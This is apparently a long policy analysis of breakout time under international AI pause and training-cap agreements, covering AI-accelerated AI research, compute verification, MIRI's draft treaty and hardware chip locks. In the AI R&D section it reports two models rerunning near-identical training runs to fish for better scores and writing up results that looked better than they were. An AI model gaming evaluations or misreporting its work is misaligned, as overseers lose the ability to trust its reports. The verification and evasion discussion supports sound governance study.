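| Possible endpoint | How close AI is to it |
|---|---|
| High biological and chemical risk by OpenAI's rating | OpenAI has treated GPT-5.6 as High since July 2026 |
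| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Imminent according to Anthropic, already reached according to Cotra |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues expect it in 2027 |
| AI designs its successor without human help | Not reached as of June 2026, as The Decoder reports from Anthropic |

For a state that already holds the best models, the breakout time could be zero or more than a year, depending on which row a treaty uses. Even if governments agreed on a row, they might struggle to tell how close a model was to it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

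### How much AI speeds up AI research

The case for the proposal depends on how much existing models help researchers build better ones. The evidence so far suggests that they help a great deal but cannot yet do all of the work without researchers.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models could complete a research project without human help. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. Researchers had recently published a successful method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen the paper or had internet access.

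Neither model came close. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so a human would have to check all of their work.

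The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still did not match its result. This suggests that the models have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out. Their failure is good evidence that AI had not reached the essay's self-improvement endpoint by October 2026, although it covers only one research problem.

It is much less informative about how long a breakout would take, because a government that broke a pause would have human researchers too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested people and models together. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This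 supports the essay's premise quite directly, since the only planned difference was the model. But it was a small trial of the method on a single task with a clear score, which much research doesn't have.

OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. Its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

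The largest estimate draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and staff. They concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as before, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

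If AI doubles overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more. Cotra reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to better methods, so in her square-root model it must have become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries are running out. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Her estimate depends on rough assumptions, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity, so the agreement between the two figures is only mild support for either.

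There are other reasons to be careful with METR's result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is much less clear from public models alone. Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's contribution. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, which coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

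Even so, METR had far better access than any outside critic, and its randomised trial points in the same direction. AI probably now speeds up AI research substantially, though no one outside the companies can say precisely by how much. If the strongest models are internal, a pause would have to cover them too, because an agreement that limits only public models sets the starting point too low and makes the breakout time look longer than it is.

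### Whether a pause could still reach the target

In September the author thought that full self-improvement was one to two years away at current rates. If companies deleted every private model stronger than the best open one, a violator would lose six to eight months of progress. Together these give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, assuming the violator regained the lost progress as fast as companies first made it. That would reach the two-year target only if the longer estimates were right.

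More recent forecasts are shorter. In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, roughly 2 to 14 months after the forecast. Their milestone is close to the essay's endpoint but not identical. Adding the same six to eight months gives a total of 8 to 22 months, and no part of that range meets the target.

The size of this change supports the author's wide margin. Less than three months earlier, the acceleration the group now infers had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of its models. METR's range also leaves a lot of room for error, since work that would take three years at the old pace would take 28 months if progress is 1.3 times as fast and 12 months if it is 3 times as fast.

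A pause would therefore need tight chip limits as well as deletion. Under Cotra's assumptions, to stretch a 15-month breakout to 30 months, governments would have to limit a violator to a quarter of the chips a leading company now uses if people did all the research, or half if AI did. The author gives no value for N and leaves the design of chip controls to others.

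## A training cap that leaves the chips in place

The September essay proposes limiting both the models and the chips that a state may hold. A simple training cap limits only the models, so the most direct way to break out is to do the forbidden training run on the chips that companies still have. The time this would take is fairly easy to estimate.

### How long the forbidden run takes

The time depends on how much arithmetic the dangerous model needs and how fast the available chips can do it:

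training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × speed per chip × fraction of that speed achieved)

The fraction is well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose the chips are H100s, which again achieve 40% of their peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and training the dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP. Nobody knows the real requirement, but some proposals set their caps at this level. A hundred thousand chips perform 4×10^19 FLOP per second, so they finish in 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. A million chips need about 29 days, and ten million need about 3 days.

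For comparison, *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum commenter, cites outside estimates that AI companies' largest training runs take three to four months. A 10^27 FLOP run of that length would use about 270,000 H100-equivalents. A government could finish sooner if it took over several companies' chips and connected them.

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. The chips process a batch of data in parallel, update the model, and move on to the next batch. More chips can handle larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches add little to what the model learns, and the chips must still process them one after another. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the delays from this sequential processing would cap training runs at around 3×10^30 FLOP on modern hardware. That is thousands of times larger than the run in the example, so the delays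 probably matter little for a run of a month, but they make the three-day figure for ten million chips less reliable.

Chips are also unevenly distributed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its data and China had 15%, though it acknowledges limitations in the Chinese data. If each country used all of these machines for the same run, China would need about five times as long as the United States. Members of a cap that leaves the chips in place would therefore have very different breakout times, and the country with the most chips would have the shortest.

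The cap does not appear in the formula. A state with a million chips needs 29 days for a 10^27 FLOP run whether the legal limit is 10^26 FLOP or the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The limit matters only because the violator might continue training a legal model instead of starting again. With a million chips, starting from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would save about three days, and starting from one trained with 10^24 FLOP would save about 42 minutes. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP therefore adds less than three days to the run.

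A low cap probably helps more in other ways. Weaker legal models give a violator less help with its research, and engineers who have never managed a training run above 10^24 FLOP may struggle with one a thousand times larger. These difficulties could add months to the breakout time, but no one can calculate how many from the cap.

### What the formula leaves out

Before the training run, the violator has to collect data, assemble a team and write software. This preparation lengthens the breakout time, but if no one notices it, it delays detection by just as much, so the response window stays the same.

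Runs can also fail. If each attempt has a 50% chance of producing the intended model, and the violator discovers a failure only at the end, it will need two attempts on average, which extends a 29-day breakout to an average of 58 days. In practice, engineers save their progress and catch many problems early, so a failure usually adds less time than a full run.

The formula also treats training as a single stage. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. The second stage can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

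The second stage adds time for a violator that starts from nothing, but a state that already has a strong legal model may be able to skip pretraining and reach the endpoint through reinforcement learning alone. A cap that counted only pretraining would allow this. Models can also give better answers when they use more computation on each one, so a state with many chips might get dangerous results from a model it had trained legally.

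These gaps depend on how a treaty counts computing. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, part of a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, set out an unusually broad method that counts all the computing that could have affected a model, including data preparation and later training. If a developer distils a large model into a small one, the large model's training counts too. However, discarded trial models do not count, so a company could use far more computing than the cap while searching for a good method.

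### Better methods shorten the run

Algorithmic progress also lowers the number of FLOP needed. Patel and Han (2026) measured this rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took the best public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

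If the two gains multiply, the requirement fell by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 1.5×10^26 in three years. A state with 100,000 chips could then train it in 43 days instead of 290 with the same chips. Aguirre cites an older study of image recognition in which the requirement fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the run would take less than 19 days.

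Neither rate is a reliable forecast. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred million times less than the run in the example, and methods that help small models do not always help large ones. But if most progress comes from better data, a cap would do little to stop it, because people can collect and filter text without doing a forbidden run.

Better methods also raise the capability of the models that a fixed cap allows. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a model that needs 10^28 FLOP today would become legal in less than four years at the slower rate and in about two and a half at the faster one. An authority could prevent this by repeatedly lowering the cap, as Aguirre proposes, but that would not restore the lost breakout time, because the chips would remain. To keep the forbidden run from taking less than 290 days, states would have to retire almost half of their chips every year.

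There are signs that progress has recently sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

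Loss also falls when a company trains on more chips, so this does not mean that the FLOP requirement is falling seven times as fast. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then within a few months fixed the problem, applied the research it had accumulated over that time and used chips it already had. If so, much of the jump would be a one-off. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also mentions a concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. He doubts this but does not rule it out, since the company tested its models on only a small amount of text.

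On the other hand, a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes believes that more efficient use of computing is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. gw's explanation fits the timing well, but it is worrying for a treaty. If one model can contain two years of improvements in methods, the FLOP requirement can fall suddenly, and negotiators who planned for a steady decline would see their breakout time shrink within months.

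Setting a limit by loss instead of FLOP would keep better methods from weakening it, because a more efficient model reaches the same loss with fewer FLOP. Pachocki suggests that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), sees advantages in this approach but also three drawbacks. Lorica summarises two problems that Anthropic raises: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The second is a breakout problem, because a company that stopped at the limit with much better methods could pass it very quickly.

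### What existing proposals would allow

In *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computing that goes into any output of an AI model. He also proposes limiting the speed at which a model computes while producing outputs to 10^20 FLOP per second. Both numbers are starting values that governments could adjust.

Aguirre limits total computing because inspectors can measure it and it roughly tracks capability, and he combines this with the speed limit to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. This is a reasonable way to decide what to forbid, but he does not derive the limits from how long a violation would take, so they don't guarantee other states any particular amount of time to respond.

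The speed limit might seem to guarantee some time. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, would need more than three years for a forbidden run of 10^28 FLOP. But the limit applies to running a model, and a country may run many models at once. If it could link ten such clusters without losing efficiency, it would perform the 10^28 FLOP in 116 days. With a hundred clusters it would need 12 days. The limit would have to cover the country's whole chip stock to guarantee a minimum breakout time. (Aguirre would also build controls into the hardware so that large clusters need regular permission to keep computing.)

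*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, is more ambitious. It proposes a response to the risk of human extinction from AI that is meant to work for at least 20 years, and one of its conditions is that AI systems must not improve other AI systems. Aguirre describes it as channelling all frontier AI development through a single international body. A reader of the announcement objected that monitoring large data centres would not easily stop people from finding better methods.

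This objection is serious given the 20-year aim. If the requirement kept falling by a factor of 1.9 a year for 20 years, the 10^27 FLOP run would shrink to about 3×10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about three months. Progress may well slow long before then. Still, any plan that relies on large data centres for two decades also needs a way to slow research, and the ban on AI systems improving one another is at least meant to do this.

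### Whether other states would notice in time

Under a cap, inspectors at a declared data centre would expect to see chips running at full power, so they would have to work out what the chips were doing. Three large studies of verification examine this problem, but their main findings are about whether inspectors could detect a forbidden run, with little on how many days they would need.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They rate a system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies as impossible to verify today and a "maybe" after five years. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that a state could train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

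*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. States could start using these with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get around them.

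Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how a data centre could prove that it had not performed a large run. It would keep a record of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check parts of the record by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre would then show that too few chip-hours remained unexplained for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.)

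The accuracy these records need depends on the number of chips. A 10^27 FLOP run takes about 690 million H100 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. The table compares this with the chip-hours that different stocks could supply in a year. It also shows how long other states would have left if they detected the run after two weeks, the time Heinonen allowed for detecting an undisguised violation by Iran.

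| H100-equivalents | Time for the run if all of them take part | Share of a year's chip-hours | Time left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | 79% | about 9 months |
| 1 million | 29 days | 8% | about 2 weeks |
| 10 million | 3 days | 0.8% | none |

To hide a training run, a violator with 100,000 chips would have to misreport most of a year's work, while one with ten million could hide the whole run in a reporting error of less than 1%. A larger stock of chips therefore makes the run harder to detect, as well as faster.

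The violator also has to choose between speed and secrecy. A government that diverted all its million chips would cut off the people and businesses that relied on them, and foreign customers might notice within hours. If it diverted a tenth of them, most services could continue, but the run would take 290 days. This tradeoff is probably the best protection a cap offers, since it costs nothing and does not depend on new technology. It works less well against a state that keeps many chips in reserve or uses them mainly for research.

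How often inspectors check matters too. In Aguirre's plan, companies would at first report their computing every quarter, using good-faith estimates. A country with a million chips could complete the forbidden run three times between reports. Reporting would be much faster in his later stages, when the hardware itself would report to an international agency.

Early detection is not enough if the response is slow. In the earlier example, governments needed three months to decide and two to act. With a million chips, the run would finish about four months before they had finished acting, even if they noticed it on the first day. To respond in time, they would have to agree in advance on what counts as a violation and who may shut down a data centre. *A Narrow Path* would have chip owners or AI developers shut down a model in an emergency, but one reader worried that they would hesitate because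 of the expense. A government that owns the chips and has decided to cheat will not cooperate at all.

Bandwidth limits could also lengthen breakout time. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but have outside links too slow for training. One such group would take about 600 years to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run. A violator would first have to rewire its data centres, which on-site inspectors could see. Scher and Thiergart think the limits would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code, although inspectors would need access to the buildings.

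A high cap also leaves inspectors with fewer sites to watch. A site with 5,000 chips would need almost 16 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could largely ignore it unless it was working with other sites. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to watch it, because it could perform that much in about six days. But Scher and Thiergart point out that a state might try to hide a large run by spreading it over many sites of this size. Twenty of them would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip country in the table.

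### Why governments might still choose a cap

The strongest practical argument for a cap is that companies could keep offering their existing services, so most people would hardly notice it. Keep the Future Human argues for keeping what it calls Tool AI, systems that people can control because they lack some combination of autonomy, generality and high capability. One example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go very well and does nothing else. A halt that removed the chips would make many such services slower or more expensive, even though they were not the reason for the agreement.

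A cap is also easier to introduce. Aguirre notes that only a few companies would face new requirements, because very few can build or operate clusters large enough to matter. The supply chain is narrow too, with one firm making the machines that print advanced chips and another manufacturing most of the chips. Under his plan, the United States could first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the limit while it negotiated with other countries. It could withdraw the request if those countries refused to take similar steps. Destroying chips would be much harder for governments to reverse.

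Some proposals would require even less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a conditional treaty in which a compute threshold triggers requirements for further development. States may be more willing to sign such an agreement than an outright ban, since it leaves companies a legal way to continue. Similarly, Aguirre would also support *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take more political will and coordination than his own plan.

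These advantages matter because an agreement can delay a breakout only if states sign it. But they come mostly from leaving the chips in place, which also makes a breakout fast. Negotiators could reduce the danger by limiting the number of chips as well as the size of runs. At today's assumed requirement of 10^27 FLOP, the run would take at least a year only if a state held no more than about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Countries with much larger stocks would have to give up most of their chips, and the cap would lose much of its appeal.

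## MIRI's 2025 draft agreement: low limits and chips gathered in monitored sites

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, for decades if necessary. It would set very low limits on training and ban some AI research. States could keep their chips and continue running existing AI models on them, but only at declared sites and under inspection.

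The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate the inspections.

### The limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first show the technical body its code and data, then get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that already exist when the agreement starts. The technical body can make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

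MIRI's 2025 draft agreement limits the FLOP used in training. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict this before training, and a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. The upper limit is a third of the FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. MIRI did not consider models of DeepSeek-V3's size dangerous, and setting the limit below that leaves a buffer against better methods. The lower limit is set high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

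The buffer is small. MIRI cites an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after publication, so the buffer could be gone before the agreement began. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the computing needed to match an existing model, might be as high as 60-fold. The buffer would then last just over three months. The head of the technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it.

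MIRI describes its upper limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence. One reader pointed out that the thresholds in EU and Californian law are 10 and 100 times higher, so governments may find MIRI's limit extreme. Another thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day, and no government could enforce a limit that low. If that reader is right, no agreement that relies on counting chips will work for long.

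### What the low limits do to a breakout

The agreement's low limits mostly freeze a violator's starting point. Any new legal model will be weak, but the agreement does not delete the old ones, so a violator would start from the best model it already had. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. Freezing the starting point is still worth a lot, because under a cap of 10^27 FLOP it would keep advancing.

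The draft would freeze AI development at a level that may already be too advanced. In 2025, MIRI judged that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up work on superintelligence. It warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, an agreement would need more invasive controls, covering how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's October 2026 assessment, which attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, suggests that the best models are now much closer to that point. Governments that signed the draft today would probably have to restrict what those models may do, or delete them.

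Low limits help more with detection. A state with 100,000 H100s could pass off a forbidden run as a legal one for the first 29 days under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but for only about seven hours under MIRI's cap. Inspectors at a large data centre would also have an easier job, since almost any large training run there would violate the cap.

### Gathering the chips

The draft requires states to place every cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. By the authors' calculation, they would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. (This assumes a less precise number format and better use of the chips, which together make them about 2.5 times as fast as in the earlier examples.)

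Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, with monitoring added. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit annual production to prevent any state from building up a stock for a quick breakout.

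At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption, repeat samples of the reported work and limit the bandwidth between chips. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The methods for verifying chip use are immature, which makes cheating easier under an ordinary cap, but under MIRI's draft companies should lose the use of their chips until the methods improve, provided that the technical body is willing to insist on the shutdown.

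The authors would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and the quickest to train a forbidden model:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found clusters this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

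Except in the top row, each deadline falls at about the time an undeclared cluster could finish a forbidden run. The treaty text is stricter than this timetable, since it gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. If the smallest clusters take two years to find, as MIRI expects, many states would be in breach from the fifth month.

### If a government seizes its own data centres

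The chips would stay on the territory of the states that have them now, and each state's police and soldiers would control the buildings, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training. With a million H100s, a 10^27 FLOP run would still take 29 days, plus any time needed to undo bandwidth limits. The chips would be in much the same position as the centrifuges Iran stored at Natanz, which stayed in the country, unlike the uranium it shipped to Russia.

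Consolidation shortens the time to detect the seizure, because other states would know about it on the day the inspectors had to leave. Early detection would not be enough if they then took three months to decide and two to act, as in the earlier example, so the draft sets much shorter deadlines. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If other states detected the seizure within a day and decided as soon as the five days were up, they would have 23 days left to stop the run. A state with ten million chips would finish the run in only three days, leaving them no time to stop it.

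A government might also keep the inspectors in place and try to deceive them. Detection would then depend on the methods for checking chip use and could take much longer.

Inspectors could not stop a seizure themselves. The draft leaves that to the other states, which could impose sanctions, sabotage the project with cyber attacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Consolidation would help these states because they would know where the chips were. The draft commits its members not to retaliate against these attacks, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise if the other bombed its data centres. MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to prevent it, and that this would deter cheating. But a government that breaks out presumably doesn't share that belief, or thinks it can control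 the result.

MIRI acknowledges that other states may also abandon the agreement and race if they have their own chips and doubt that they can stop the violator. Leaving chips in place therefore creates a risk that breakout time does not measure, since one state's breakout could lead to several.

Another weakness is that the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Members can request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, which requires the host to grant access within 24 hours, but the council must approve each inspection by consensus. If one vetoed an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies. It could still take protective action, which does not need the council's advance approval.

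MIRI's paper mentions three arrangements that would give other states more control over the chips. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could have locks that need regular approval from several countries. Or states could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips if their owner left the agreement. Any of these could lengthen a breakout considerably, because the violator would have to repair, unlock or replace its chips before it could train anything.

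The draft requires none of them, although it lists remote deactivation as a possible monitoring method. MIRI cites an estimate that secure controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes the chips' owner would face serious consequences if caught tampering. A government that had already expelled the inspectors would have much less to lose, so the controls would need to be stronger.

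A state may also leave legally, with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. This requirement protects against a breakout only if the government complies, and a government planning a breakout would have no reason to. The paper notes that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

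### How many chips would inspectors miss?

All of this applies to declared chips. To find undeclared ones, the draft would combine mandatory reporting with sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews, whistleblowers and payments to owners who hand over their chips. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. It is uncertain whether they could find sites with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 would likely be quite difficult to find. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier draft, adds that other countries would find it hard to verify that a government had collected its citizens' chips.

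In MIRI's reply to the objection that states would cheat, Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If one state controlled all of them and could use them together, a 10^27 FLOP run would take about eight years at the low end and 58 days at the high end. The breakout time for the covert path is therefore almost unknown, even if we knew how many FLOP a dangerous model needs.

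Chip smuggling into China shows why the count is so uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method started with the almost 300,000 chips in indictments and press investigations, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gave a median of about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, and gave a median of about 700,000.

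The range is wide mainly because no one knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. The ends of its final range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 22 days.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal in China, and many may be in commercial data centres that inspectors would find easily. Proving that a declaration is complete would be harder. If China declared 400,000 smuggled chips, inspectors could not tell from Epoch AI's range whether that was all of them or only a quarter. Sales records work well for chips sold openly, but they would give the wrong destination for many smuggled ones.

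Smuggling leaves other traces, such as mismatched trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Inspectors can learn from a gap like this that chips are missing, but not where they are.

The number of hidden chips should fall over time as they wear out, but MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast. Meanwhile, better methods would let the remaining chips do more.

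### The ban on research

This is the main reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train models across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To verify the ban, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI companies.

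The ban could greatly slow the decline in breakout time. Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 H100s, which would take 290 days to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run today. If the FLOP needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of three each year, in five years those chips could train an equally capable model in just over a day. Scher guesses that progress would slow to perhaps a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI. At that rate, the training run would still take about 46 days after five years.

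The research ban would be difficult to enforce. Scher called its verification one of the weak points of the earlier draft, and MIRI says that it still has no precise definition of the research it wants to restrict. Limits on chips would not stop the research either. MIRI cites early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A covert project would have more trouble testing its ideas at scale, because training runs above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips could use only methods from an approved list, and anything else in the code would be evidence of banned research.

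A few discoveries could also cut the FLOP requirement more than years of gradual progress would. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven on its own. Scher's guess assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, officials would have to monitor how everyone used those systems as well as what 500 people were working on.

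### Costs, objections and the 2026 versions

The paper acknowledges that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. It also acknowledges that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers and data centres. But it argues that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could have unrivalled power.

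Readers have also asked about countries and groups outside the agreement. One suggested that drug cartels might buy up chips that no longer had a legal use and hire AI researchers. Scher answered that most chips would still have a legal use, since companies could keep running existing models on them. This gives owners a reason to declare their chips, which is an advantage of monitoring chips over banning them. To constrain states that refuse to join, MIRI relies on the narrow supply chain for chips. It thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips if the United States, China and their allies were all members.

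A harder objection is that a halt would leave governments without evidence of what a secret project could achieve. They could run a supervised project with as many chips as they thought a violator might have, to see how far it got. Scher has mixed feelings about this, since the project could itself create the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. But without such a project, estimates of the covert breakout time would become less reliable every year.

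In Scher's August 2025 talk, the cluster limit was eight H100-equivalents and a new international agency was in charge. By November the limit had doubled and the United States and China had the final say. The draft has changed little since its publication, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identified a gap in the definition of a covered cluster that let a violator spread training over many small undeclared sites. The definition now also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and makes it much easier to detect.

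MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) and the conference version (July 2026) keep the same training limits. If gains are threefold each year, as the authors estimate, the buffer below DeepSeek-V3 is now gone.

MIRI also considered whether leaving the chips in place makes breakout time too short. It writes that if states decommissioned both the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing existing AI services, because it expects strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement to be enough.

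## Disabling chips or removing them

MIRI's draft would leave states with working chips, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden run almost at once. Negotiators could make this harder by requiring chips with locks that block unapproved work, or by destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them. The breakout time would then include the time a violator needs to get usable chips back. That may be a decade or more if the factories have been closed, but no one can estimate it well for locked chips.

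### How a hardware lock would work

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a design that gives each AI chip a second processor and a tamper-resistant case. The second processor can report the AI chip's activity in a form that other states can check. It can also block certain work, such as training a model above a FLOP limit if the model hasn't passed safety checks. If someone tampers with the case, the device should disable itself.

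The rules would be part of the device's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The device would accept new rules only if all or a large share of the member states had signed them cryptographically. A government that left the agreement would still have its chips but could not rewrite their rules alone.

Permission to use a chip could also expire. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need a signed licence from the government of the country where they operate. If a government said it had lost a shipment, it could reassure other governments by proving that it was denying those chips a licence.

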